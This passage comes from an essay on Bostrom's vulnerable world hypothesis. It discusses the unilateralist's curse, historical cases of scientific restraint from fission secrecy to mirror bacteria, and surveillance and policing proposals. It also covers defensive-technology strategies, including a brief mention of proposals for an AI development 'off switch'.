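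A commenter on *Consequences of increased ability to kill* imagines a threatened space colony where one party demands regular brain scans for everybody and forced treatment for those who look dangerous. The party wins a civil war over the question and imposes the scans on its opponents. In a milder version, a lower class avoids the scans but is allowed only pre-industrial technology. The commenter thinks that people who face annihilation will accept what they previously thought unthinkable. This is a problem for anyone who prefers restraint because it avoids coercion.

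More compassion might not help with the most extreme people. Someone who wanted to end suffering by ending all life might become more determined if a treatment made him feel others' pain more keenly.

### What a smaller residual would achieve

Bostrom estimates that even if moral enhancement, better schools or better psychiatry halved the number of people willing to destroy civilization, the danger would fall by perhaps only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to do so with a future technology.

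He suggests treating every order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. The number required is then as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Devastation follows if the actual number of destroyers is at least as large as the number required. Let the possibilities cover k orders of magnitude, and suppose there are just enough destroyers today to reach the top of the range. Halving their number moves it down the scale by the logarithm of 2, which is about 0.30 of an order of magnitude, so

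**share of the risk removed ≈ 0.30 ÷ k**

This is 10 per cent if k = 3 and 5 per cent if k = 6. Cutting the number of destroyers tenfold would remove a third of the risk in the first case and a sixth in the second. Halving the risk would require dividing their number by about 32 if k = 3 and by 1,000 if k = 6.

Bostrom gives the example of a technology that might let an average person kill one million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everybody, with each outcome about equally likely. If each attacker strikes once, killing 15 per cent of humanity takes about 1,200 attackers in the first case, 120 in the second, 12 in the third, two in the fourth and one in the last. A residual of 8,000 attackers is enough in all five cases, and halving it to 4,000 would not change that. Reducing it to 100 would prevent devastation in only the first two of the five cases.

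Halving p still halves the expected number of catastrophes, as in the formula at the start of the report. But when the expected number is high, as with Torres's buttons, halving it hardly changes the chance of at least one catastrophe. When the expected number is only 0.1, halving it nearly halves that chance, from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent. Restraint therefore helps most where attempts are already unlikely, which usually means where few people have access.

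Bostrom makes an exception for that situation, so he sees value in screening laboratory staff while a technique is new. Screening also does less harm in small groups. A test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless people would flag 80 million if applied to the whole world, but only ten out of 1,000 job applicants, whom the laboratories could replace.

He is also more hopeful about states. Where only a handful of governments hold a weapon, a change of attitude in a few of them could make a large difference, and a first-strike advantage would be less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. He is less hopeful about harms that add up from millions of small acts. He supposes that half the world's population would do something ruinous if it saved them more than perhaps 1 per cent of their income. Doubling people's altruism might raise that threshold to 2 per cent,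 but this would prevent disaster only if the saving lay between 1 and 2 per cent.

### Well-meaning people who disagree

Good motives would not be enough even if everybody had them. The unilateralist's curse, which the first section introduced, arises when any member of a well-meaning group can take a step alone. Suppose the step is harmful, and each of N people has a probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

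**1 − (1 − p)^N**

If 20 people each independently have a 5 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. With 100 people it is over 99 per cent. This is true even though nobody in the group is reckless and, on average, 19 out of 20 would judge correctly if asked.

Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as an example. Until the late 1970s probably only four governments knew its mechanism, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War by keeping policy in the hands of a small elite. They worked out the mechanism and published it, accepting that this might help other countries build the bomb.

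Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. The most obvious is for the people concerned to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This fails if they cannot find one another, or if the information is dangerous to share.

Each person can also make allowance for the curse. Someone about to act alone should ask how good the idea is likely to be, given that everyone else who could have acted has decided against it. In one version of the model, a lone decision-maker should act whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. With two people, each should act only if the estimate exceeds about half the typical error, and with four, only if it exceeds the full typical error. Few people can do this calculation for a real decision, but it is clear enough that the threshold should rise with the number of people who could act.

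The last remedy, summed up in the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought," is to leave the decision to somebody else or to the group while continuing to think for oneself. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person decide, would remove the bias, but it would not protect against that person's mistakes. More sensibly, people can defer to existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote among those able to act, or, if they cannot communicate, follow the result they would expect from such a vote. National law is of limited use when other countries have the same capability, because the most permissive country then decides for everyone.

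There are reasons to doubt that people should generally behave like this. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what now counts as progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, lists several such people, including Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who declined to treat a missile alarm as an attack. It argues that conformity, punishment and the difficulty of improving anything already hold people back too much. It also argues that in fields such as weapons technology, everybody understands the harm, so altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor.

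The *Progressive* affair is a counterexample to that last claim. But the reply holds for most of life, where others can correct a mistake and a success may benefit everyone. The case for deference is much stronger for the few acts that nobody could undo, and scientists have faced several decisions that seemed irreversible at the time.

### Szilard and the chain reaction

In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might be possible. On 2 February Leo Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to ask whether physicists might agree to withhold such results. Enrico Fermi, who was doing similar experiments at Columbia University, disliked the idea but went along with it.

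Joliot-Curie refused to withhold his results because he saw little point in silence when word was already getting out elsewhere. His group reported in *Nature* in March that fission releases neutrons, and in April estimated that each fission releases between three and four. The Columbia physicists then published as well. Within days of the April paper, physicists in Germany had written to their government about the possibility of an explosive. The campaign for secrecy needed every capable group to agree, so his refusal ended it.

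Some physicists had kept quiet without being asked. Bostrom and colleagues recount that Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realized in 1939 that a chain reaction could produce an explosion of unprecedented power and at first vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought it likely that the Germans were working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, and Bostrom and colleagues credit him with setting off the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Conscience motivated his several years of work on the weapon as well as his initial silence and his departure.

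Secrecy worked better in 1940. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite absorbs few neutrons and is therefore suitable for a reactor. German physicists relied on their own, less favourable measurement and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much the missing paper mattered. In June, however, two American physicists published their discovery of element 93, a step towards plutonium, and the British protested. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit organized a committee to review papers on fission, and journal editors agreed to consult it before printing them.

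Szilard started the effort to withhold fission research out of conscience, but it held because journal editors could turn away papers from authors who disagreed. The war also helped, because it is easier to persuade scientists to keep a discovery from an enemy than from everyone, and the same scientists soon shared theirs with their own governments. In 1942, however, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American journals, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project.

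### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some feared that they might create a germ carrying cancer genes or new resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they had discussed the danger. As far as anyone knows, their colleagues complied until February 1975, when some 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on conditions for resuming the work.

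Bostrom and colleagues treat the pause as an example of their remedy, in which a group replaces individual judgment with a joint procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* cites it as a precedent for recent calls to halt research. The pause is probably the best evidence that scientists' consciences can restrain them, because no funder or law compelled anyone at that stage.

Conditions also favoured restraint in this case. Few laboratories yet had the skill, and their leading members signed the letter. They were giving up only a few months of work, and because their rivals had stopped too, no one would fall far behind. The conference recommended safeguards that let most of the work continue, including the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, made the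 recommendations binding conditions for its grants. Scientists who ignored them now risked losing their funding, which mattered more in the long run than the letter. The feared germs never appeared, and the agency later relaxed the rules.

### He Jiankui's edited babies

The organizers of Asilomar left the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. By 2015 the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which was cheap and easy to use, had made it practical. That year an international summit of scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos until the safety questions were resolved and there was broad agreement that doing so was right.

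In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos in which he had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Their father had HIV, but doctors already had safe ways to keep a father from passing on the virus, so the girls gained little in return for unknown risks. He said he was proud of the work. He had helped write ethical principles for gene editing, and he seems to have believed that he was helping families.

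This is close to a pure case of the curse. If 200 laboratories had the skill, and each had only a 1 per cent chance of deciding that the time had come, the chance that at least one would go ahead was 87 per cent. Conscience presumably restrained nearly all of them, but the experiment still happened. Several foreign scientists knew of his plans or of the pregnancy beforehand, and some advised him against it, but none stopped him.

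Chinese guidelines had forbidden pregnancies with gene-edited embryos since 2003 but carried no serious penalty. In 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally, found that his team had forged ethical review documents, and sentenced him to three years in prison. China then made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. He was punished only after the children were born. Such a delay is tolerable when the harm is confined to a few people, but punishing someone after the release of a self-spreading organism would do nothing to stop it.

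### Mirror bacteria

All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" molecules and its DNA from "right-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) jointly warned that such an organism might escape immune defences, as well as the viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check, because all of these work by fitting molecules of the usual shape. Common bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness, so a mirror version might find enough to eat outside the laboratory. The group could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

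Most of the 38 authors at first doubted that the risk was serious. They considered making the organism depend on a nutrient that does not occur in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard, and another scientist could remove it. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops would protect only part of what was at risk, because nobody could distribute them across every ecosystem.

They published their warning with a 299-page technical report, whereas Szilard had tried to persuade colleagues privately. They judged that the capability was at least a decade away and would require large investments, so a reader with bad intentions could do little with the warning. Openness would be far more dangerous for a weapon that anybody could build from a description. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* takes a similar position, calling secrecy infeasible and recommending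 cooperation with other scientific powers, especially China.

Adamala and colleagues did not rely on conscience alone. They asked funders to refuse support, and recommended rules to stop anyone making a complete mirror genome or set of mirror proteins. They also wanted governments to consider passing new laws and monitoring sales of the chemical ingredients. They aimed to ensure that anyone who tried anyway would face many difficult, slow and expensive steps.

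Voluntary restraint on mirror life has held so far. Biosecurity specialists writing in Think Global Health knew of no scientist who still had creating it as a long-term goal. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that the risks are not severe. As of February 2026, no one had reported a reproducing mirror organism, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life*.

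Scientists lose little by not creating mirror bacteria, which makes this an easier test of restraint than nuclear physics was. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that nuclear weapons gave their owners a strategic advantage, while mirror bacteria appear to lack substantial benefits. Chemists can already make useful mirror molecules, including ingredients of approved drugs, without a living organism.

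Funders have begun to reinforce individual restraint. In July 2026 the United States banned federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that give a biological agent harmful new properties. The ban extends to the creation of mirror organisms, according to a footnote quoted in Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026). Violators can lose their grants and become ineligible for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that Britain's national funding agency has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

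There is little legislation so far. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the American policy, notes that no government had passed legislation against mirror-life research and that scientists were divided over a ban. The American government wants a law to cover privately funded work, but Congress would have to approve it. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium, but it cannot impose one.

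Scientists also disagree about how far research towards a mirror bacterium should go. Some would stop before making a mirror ribosome, which would assemble the cell's proteins. A stricter limit would hold up useful research, while a looser one would leave fewer steps to a mirror bacterium for anyone who ignored the limit. Bostrom and colleagues raise a related problem with letting those able to carry out a project vote on whether to do it. People who think the project is a bad idea stop building the skills for it, so the capable group consists increasingly of people who favour it. The scientists who have abandoned mirror life may one day be outside that group.

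Building a mirror cell is also getting easier. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, by scientists at the National University of Singapore, describes a synthetic cell that researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled from non-living components in 2026. The cell copied its own genome, grew and divided for a few generations. It was made of ordinary molecules and was not fully alive, but the same methods could eventually help build a mirror cell. A privately funded researcher has no federal grant to lose, and in most countries little would stop them except the expense and the opinion of colleagues.

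## The view that only stronger institutions can prevent catastrophe

Bostrom argues that general protection against future dangerous inventions would require much stronger institutions, both within countries and between them. Each country's authorities would have to be able to stop almost anyone from carrying out an act of mass destruction. An international authority would have to restrain governments even when they had strong reasons to devastate one another. The barriers around mirror life are too weak to meet this standard.

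Bostrom does not quite recommend such institutions. His paper says little about their drawbacks, which he considers serious and already well known, and concludes only that the vulnerable world hypothesis adds a reason in favour of them. The strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

### Ruling out the alternatives

Bostrom argues for stronger institutions by rejecting every alternative as a general solution. He thinks most of the alternatives are worth using against some dangers, but each fails in some cases.

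| Remedy | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| Giving up dangerous research | Nobody recognizes the danger in time, or somebody else continues |
| Changing people's motives | One remaining attacker is enough |
| Secrecy | Another scientist makes the same discovery |
| Controlling materials | The ingredients are already everywhere |
| Deterrence | The attacker is willing to die |
| Greater caution | Less careful people get the same technology |

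If one laboratory proceeds cautiously but its rivals do not, the danger hardly changes. Studying a risk reduces it only if somebody acts on the findings, and published findings may help attackers decide what to try.

Safety usually comes from several imperfect barriers working together, so showing that each can fail proves little unless they would all fail at once. In "easy nukes" they do, because the method is public, the ingredients are in every house and a few hundred undeterred people are enough. Bostrom's argument by elimination is convincing for an invention like that, but much less so for a weapon with one scarce ingredient, where an ordinary control might provide most of the protection. How far the argument justifies drastic institutions therefore depends on how likely an invention like "easy nukes" is, which nobody knows.

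### Why neither level is enough alone

Police mostly catch people after a crime. *Preventive policing* means monitoring people and stopping them before they complete a forbidden act. Bostrom wants it to work extremely reliably, even against people whom no threat can deter, but only for acts that nearly everybody opposes.

That limit probably makes the task easier. Huemer writes that the Soviet bloc had very little crime because the state constantly spied on its people. One of his readers agreed that there was little violence, but said their parents had seen a huge amount of bribery and theft of state property when they travelled there. This is only one family's recollection, but it makes sense that surveillance would work better against acts that neighbours and police abhor than against acts they commit themselves.

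Even a government with perfect policing would still be free to attack other countries. In "safe first strike", the danger comes from two governments that fear each other, and knowing everything about its own citizens would not make either feel safer. Bostrom thinks such policing might even make war worse, because the bloodiest wars depended on states that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. Likewise, in "worse global warming", a government that could enforce any limit on emissions might still refuse to adopt one while its neighbours polluted freely.

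Effective global governance would deal with both cases. An international authority could order states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and inspect those states as intrusively as necessary, or it could keep some weapons itself in case a country tried to rebuild its own. It would not have to govern anything else. For Bostrom's purposes, it could even be a single superpower strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency.

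A treaty does not stop a lone attacker, who is not a party to it. Global governance would still matter against such people, because preventive policing has to cover every country. Suppose this policing worked perfectly for 95 per cent of the world's people and did not exist for the other 5 per cent. If everyone had access to the weapon and one person in a million tried to use it each year, people in the unpoliced countries would still make 400 attempts a year, even if no attacker moved there to avoid the police. Bostrom compares a state that refuses to monitor its citizens, perhaps out of respect for their privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

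He believes the two capacities together would protect civilization against most vulnerabilities, but not reliably against "surprising strangelets", where well-meaning and well-coordinated people weigh the evidence, wrongly conclude that an experiment is safe, and run it. A world authority could make the same mistake, and the police would have no reason to intervene.

The historical record gives limited reason to expect cooperation on this scale. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear weapons might annihilate them, and giving up most of the weapons would also have saved a great deal of money. Bostrom puts the world's total spending on them at well over $10 trillion. The superpowers still achieved only limited disarmament. Governments did much better with the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but giving up those chemicals did not leave any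 country vulnerable to a rival.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what sufficiently strong policing might look like. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. In Bostrom's version, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software uses hand movements, nearby objects and other clues to classify what the wearer is doing.

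If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station reviews the recording. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, as in most buildings and vehicles. Encryption does not keep messages private, because the cameras can capture what people type and read. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation requires them. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other uses such a system could have.

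Bostrom does not estimate what the system would cost, but he says that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world output. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the cost would have been $1.08 trillion. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2019) projected that year's output at $86.6 trillion at market exchange rates and $141.9 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. The cost is 1.24 per cent of the first figure and 0.76 per cent of the second, so Bostrom's claim is true only at purchasing power parity.

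That may not be the right measure. Officers' wages vary with local prices, but cameras and computer chips sell for roughly the same price everywhere, so market exchange rates suit them better. At market exchange rates, the price would have had to fall to about $112.

The world economy has since grown enough to make the choice less important. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts output in 2025 at $118.2 trillion at market exchange rates, and the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* gives almost the same figure. Covering eight billion people at $140 each would cost about 0.95 per cent of that. Part of the growth is inflation, however, which would presumably have raised the price of the tags too. The share would also vary widely between countries. Where output is $1,000 per person, the system would cost 14 per cent of it, so richer countries would have to pay.

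Bostrom thinks that at $140 the system would plausibly save money, because less crime would mean less spending on police, courts and prisons. The cost would depend heavily on how often the software alerted an officer. If each alert took an officer ten minutes and officers worked 1,800 hours a year, one alert per wearer per year would require about 740,000 officers. With one alert per wearer per day, the number would rise to 270 million, and their pay would be more than twice the whole budget even at $10,000 a year each.

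### What makes an attack stoppable

According to Bostrom, whether such policing could work depends on how long an attacker needs to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether the police can distinguish them from things people should be free to do.

Time matters because every additional week is another opportunity to notice something. If the police have a chance q of discovering a project in any given week, and the project takes n weeks, then

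**chance of escaping discovery = (1 − q)^n**

With q at 10 per cent, a project that takes one week escapes detection nine times in ten, while one that takes a year escapes about once in 240 times. If q were 20 per cent, about one year-long project in 110,000 would escape, which is better than the one in 80,000 that the first section required. These figures assume that each week brings an independent chance of detection, but somebody who has found a blind spot in the first week can usually go on using it.

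The police would have a far better chance of stopping "moderately easy bio-doom" than "easy nukes". Five people working for a year have to meet, talk, buy supplies and keep a laboratory running, and any of them may lose their nerve. If someone needs only an afternoon and a battery, the police have just a few hours to notice, work out what is happening and arrive. Governments don't need to act this quickly in "worse global warming", because dangerous emissions take years to build up. They can fine polluters afterwards, and it does not matter if a few go unpunished.

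Visibility can't solve the third problem, because a scientist growing a virus for a vaccine and another growing it for an attack may do the same things until almost the last day. Even cameras worn around their necks might not reveal which one is planning an attack before then.

### Eight million innocent suspects

Guilty behaviour is especially hard to distinguish from innocent behaviour when almost everybody is innocent. Suppose that one person in a million is planning mass murder, or 8,000 people worldwide. A detector that is 99.9 per cent accurate would flag 999 in every 1,000 plotters, but also one in every 1,000 innocent people.

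| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plotters (8,000) | 7,992 | 8 |
| Innocent people (about 8 billion) | about 8 million | about 7.99 billion |

The detector flags about 1,000 innocent people for each plotter it finds. It also misses eight plotters, which is unacceptable if even one of them can destroy civilization.

All this assumes that the detector judges each person only once. If it made an independent judgment every day with the same error rate, 31 per cent of innocent people would come under suspicion at least once a year.

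If a second test were as accurate as the first but made different mistakes, applying it to the people already flagged would reduce the innocent suspects from eight million to about 8,000, roughly one for each plotter. It would also double the number of missed plotters to 16. But the two tests' mistakes would probably overlap, since a vaccine researcher who looks alarming to one observer will look alarming to the next.

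The harm from these errors depends on what happens to the people flagged. Wrongly imprisoning someone is far worse than asking them a brief question over an audio link. Bostrom imagines that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that is 800,000 innocent prisoners. The detector in the example would wrongly flag ten times that many people, so even a terrified public might not accept its results as grounds for arrest. Bostrom also mentions a gentler policy of only denying people under weak suspicion the equipment and materials they would need for a plot.

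### Watching fewer people and fewer things

Bostrom suggests that efforts to make civilization safer might begin with gentler measures like these in the fields where trouble seems most likely. In biology, he would have governments track important materials and equipment more closely, make suppliers verify their customers' identities, improve protection for whistleblowers, and discourage amateur genetic engineering by requiring licences. He doubts that the benefits of amateur projects such as glow-in-the-dark house plants justify spreading the relevant skills to people who are not accountable to anyone.

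Licensing reduces the number of people with access and also makes attackers easier to distinguish. If only licensed laboratories may own a machine, keeping one in a garage is itself an offence, and the police can seize it without having to work out what the owner intends, as they would if anyone could own one.

Personnel checks address the danger from people inside those laboratories. In the United States, institutions that handle the most dangerous pathogens must assess whether their employees are suitable, and federal agencies also vet those employees. Bostrom sees two weaknesses. Countries don't coordinate their rules, so a bad actor can look for a country with laxer ones, and the rules focus on physical samples, while the danger increasingly comes from information and techniques.

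A monitored service, like the one Bostrom proposes for DNA synthesis, goes further than a licence because the customer never gets the machine. Regulators have to watch a few companies' orders instead of thousands of machines, and they can change the rules for everybody at once. Wrongly stopping an order also does little harm. If the companies handled ten million orders a year and wrongly stopped one in 1,000, they would have to make 10,000 inquiries, and most of those customers would get their orders a little late. The arrangement works until machines become cheap enough to build at home, or until a company opens in a country that doesn't supervise it.

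Liability would make sellers do some of the checking. A reader of *The Case for Tyranny* argued that if gun makers and sellers were liable for what buyers did with guns, they would create the best background checks in history overnight. The same might be true of laboratory equipment. A seller who screens buyers to avoid ordinary lawsuits over deaths and injuries would probably also turn away some potential mass murderers.

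No company can pay for a catastrophe. If courts valued each life at only $1 million, 100 million deaths would create a debt of $100 trillion, close to a year's world output. A company with $1 billion in assets would be bankrupt after 1,000 deaths, so the threat of lawsuits gives it no further reason to prevent a larger disaster. Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, because the insurer has more to lose and can inspect its clients. But no insurer could cover $100 trillion, and a policy pays out only if courts and claimants survive.

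A tax could make AI companies pay for risk in advance. Nielsen points out that markets provide too little safety because its benefits go to everybody, and he suggests taxing AI companies for the harm their products do. He also wonders about an "AI danger tax", similar to a carbon tax, that would account for future harm. The government would receive the money whether or not a disaster followed, but officials would have to put a price on an event that has never happened. Nielsen also expects some dangerous projects to come from anonymous groups with hardly any funding, and a tax would do little to restrain them.

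### Looking for threats and learning little else

If some monitoring is necessary, engineers might be able to limit what the monitors learn. A sniffer dog at an airport shows whether a suitcase contains explosives without revealing what else is inside. Some cryptographic methods have a similar effect. For example, private set intersection lets two organizations find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. A supplier could use it to check its customers against a police list.

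Bostrom uses the term "structured transparency" for a surveillance system that could operate only if several independent parties agreed, and that would give each official only the information needed for a particular decision. One could, for instance, divide a decryption key among a court, a parliament and a civil liberties group so that none of them could open a recording alone. He thinks there may be no fundamental obstacle to a system that is both effective and fairly resistant to misuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

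Nielsen's "provably beneficial surveillance" is more ambitious. He rejects the Panopticon as it stands, saying it would make the world safe but leave everyone living under Big Brother. He wants a system that detects and suppresses catastrophic dangers while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's, including privacy and the freedom to develop most science and technology. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, some of which could be mathematical proofs about the software. Others would have to be practical safeguards, since nobody can prove mathematically how officials will behave.

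Nielsen has no design yet, but he notes that most existing surveillance agencies have little outside oversight, seldom share the work among organizations with different motives, and often face no effective competition. Changing any of these would be an obvious improvement. He also cites David Brin's *The Transparent Society* (1998), which argued that citizens should be able to watch the authorities as closely as the authorities watch them. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected that this ignores the difference in power between the two, since seeing a policeman's papers does not protect you from him. Huemer insists that if everyone must be monitored constantly, government officials especially should be.

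Nielsen takes some hope from technology companies. Apple knows more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens, yet such companies seem to have done individuals surprisingly little harm. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Apple has no duty to find every potential mass murderer and no power to arrest one. An agency with both would have to act on far more of what it learned and deal with the eight million innocent suspects.

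Monitoring machines might be less intrusive than monitoring people. One of Huemer's readers suggested that every dangerous device run software that would sound an alarm or shut the device down if someone misused it. Huemer replied that people would disable the software or disconnect the dangerous part from the computer. That seems right for a machine in a private garage, but a company that rents out access to its own machine could keep the software running.

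All these methods are best at finding what they were designed or trained to find. A dog trained to smell explosives will not detect a vial of smallpox. The less a system reveals about ordinary life, the more precisely its designers must know what an attack looks like, so privacy is hardest to preserve when the system must detect dangers that nobody has foreseen.

### Must protection be general?

A critic can accept most of Bostrom's reasoning and still deny that anyone needs a general system of control. One reader asked Huemer why a state could not strictly control the few technologies that could kill millions and otherwise leave people alone. Non-proliferation controls already do roughly this for nuclear materials, and biologists recognized the danger of mirror bacteria in good time.

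Huemer doubts that anyone can foresee every danger of this kind. Bostrom adds that governments may have only days or even hours to respond to one. A leading laboratory might publish an apparently harmless result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anybody could use it for mass destruction. Negotiating a treaty or building a surveillance system takes years, so governments would need to have both in place beforehand.

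Another reader of *The Case for Tyranny* expected more warning than that. He argued that before anyone could wipe out humanity, somebody would presumably manage something smaller, such as disabling the internet or the financial markets, and the world could then decide on strong measures. This is plausible for weapons that improve step by step, but it gives no reassurance about a contagious pathogen, because its first successful use might be the worst.

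Universal surveillance would also have trouble with unforeseen dangers. Software can't recognize the steps of an attack that nobody has imagined, although it might detect someone talking about mass murder. Its advantage is speed. Once the blogger's post had appeared, the authorities could update the system within hours to look for the new threat, while inspectors and licensing offices were still writing their rules. The system would be much less useful against someone who made the same discovery and kept quiet. Universal surveillance therefore protects best against a danger that becomes public suddenly and needs only common materials. That includes "easy nukes", but not every danger that might surprise us.

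Bostrom considers a compromise in which governments build the surveillance system in advance but hardly use it until an emergency. He admits that this would create a ready-made tool for tyranny. Nielsen would consider a regime like the Panopticon only if the vulnerable world hypothesis were very probably true and a catastrophic technology were imminent. If Bostrom is right about the timing, it would be too late by then to start building the system.

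A narrower version of the same argument about timing appears in AI policy. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, propose an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt the most advanced AI development everywhere. They favour an eventual halt, but argue that even people who doubt its necessity should want governments to be able to order one. They want researchers to study control of specialized chips, among other tools. Training the most capable systems takes many thousands of these chips, so inspectors could monitor data centres without monitoring most people. Barnett and Scher warn that this could change. If dangerous systems came to need only a few ordinary computers, inspectors would again have to watch everybody.

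## The view that technology can prevent the harm

Inspectors would have less reason to watch everybody if attempts at mass murder failed. Engineers can try to achieve this in three ways. They can build safeguards into the dangerous tool, such as the locks on nuclear weapons or the training that makes an AI model refuse certain requests. They can build defences that stop an attack, such as vaccines, missile interceptors or reinforced cockpit doors on airliners. Or they can make society more resilient to damage by storing food, keeping spare parts for the power grid or building shelters.

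A safeguard works only against people who use a tool that somebody else designed. A manufacturer can program a desktop DNA synthesizer not to make smallpox genes, but anyone able to build such a machine at home can leave that restriction out. Defences can work even when the attacker's tool has no safeguard, but their designers have to know roughly what kind of attack to expect. Resilience needs the least foresight. A year's supply of grain is as useful after a volcanic eruption as after a nuclear war, although it doesn't help people killed in the initial disaster.

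### Developing the protection first

Bostrom's main principle for technology policy is *differential technological development*. He argues that researchers and funders should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce it. The first part is the relinquishment of dangerous research described in an earlier section. For the second, he suggests better monitoring of disease outbreaks, better air filters, and ways to detect secret weapons programmes.

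The aim is to develop protection before the weapon, or as soon after it as possible. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability opens when somebody discovers an easy way to cause mass destruction and closes when affordable protection exists. If the chance of disaster is 1 per cent in each year that the vulnerability is open, the total risk is about 18 per cent over 20 years and about 5 per cent over five years.

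Scientists sometimes excuse dangerous work by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. Bostrom replies that a scientist's work nearly always makes the discovery happen a little sooner. If the work made no difference to the timing, he argues, it would be a waste of money and should stop for that reason.

The principle is hard to apply because one discovery often serves both purposes. Researchers who make viruses more contagious say the results will help them prepare vaccines. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". His claim describes much of biology well, but it is too strong as a general rule, since an air filter is no use to an attacker.

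Nielsen also argues that the order of invention partly determines whether something is a "recipe for ruin". Long-range missiles would have been much less frightening if somebody had built an effective shield first. But he thinks there may also be "dominant" recipes, which would be extremely difficult to defend against no matter what else people had invented. His extreme example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface. He finds this implausible, but the only protection would be never to develop the science that led to it. Bostrom likewise accepts that differential development does not solve a vulnerability in which destruction keeps the advantage permanently.

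### Defence without a central controller

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a political version of the idea, which he calls *d/acc*, in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or differential. Like Bostrom, he wants protective technologies to come first, but he prefers those that people can adopt without giving anyone power over them. For example, clean indoor air protects everyone in the room, and encryption protects a message whether or not its sender trusts the government. A database of everyone's movements might stop as many attacks, but its operators could also use it against everyone else.

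He also argues from history that people in places that are easy to defend, such as the Swiss mountains, have often been able to govern themselves, so technology that favours the defender might let everyone do the same. This is a loose generalization, since many tyrants have also ruled from fortresses.

In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin considered what to do if very powerful AI arrived before the defences did. He would begin with legal liability. If that proved too weak, he would want the world to be able to cut its AI computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI machines would stop unless three international bodies signed an approval every week, and the approval would cover all the machines or none, so nobody could use it to favour particular owners. This is central control, although far narrower than Bostrom's Panopticon. In a later essay, *The importance of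 full-stack openness and verifiability* (2025), he argued that people should be able to check the hardware and software they rely on. Otherwise the users of a decentralized defence would still have to trust whoever made it.

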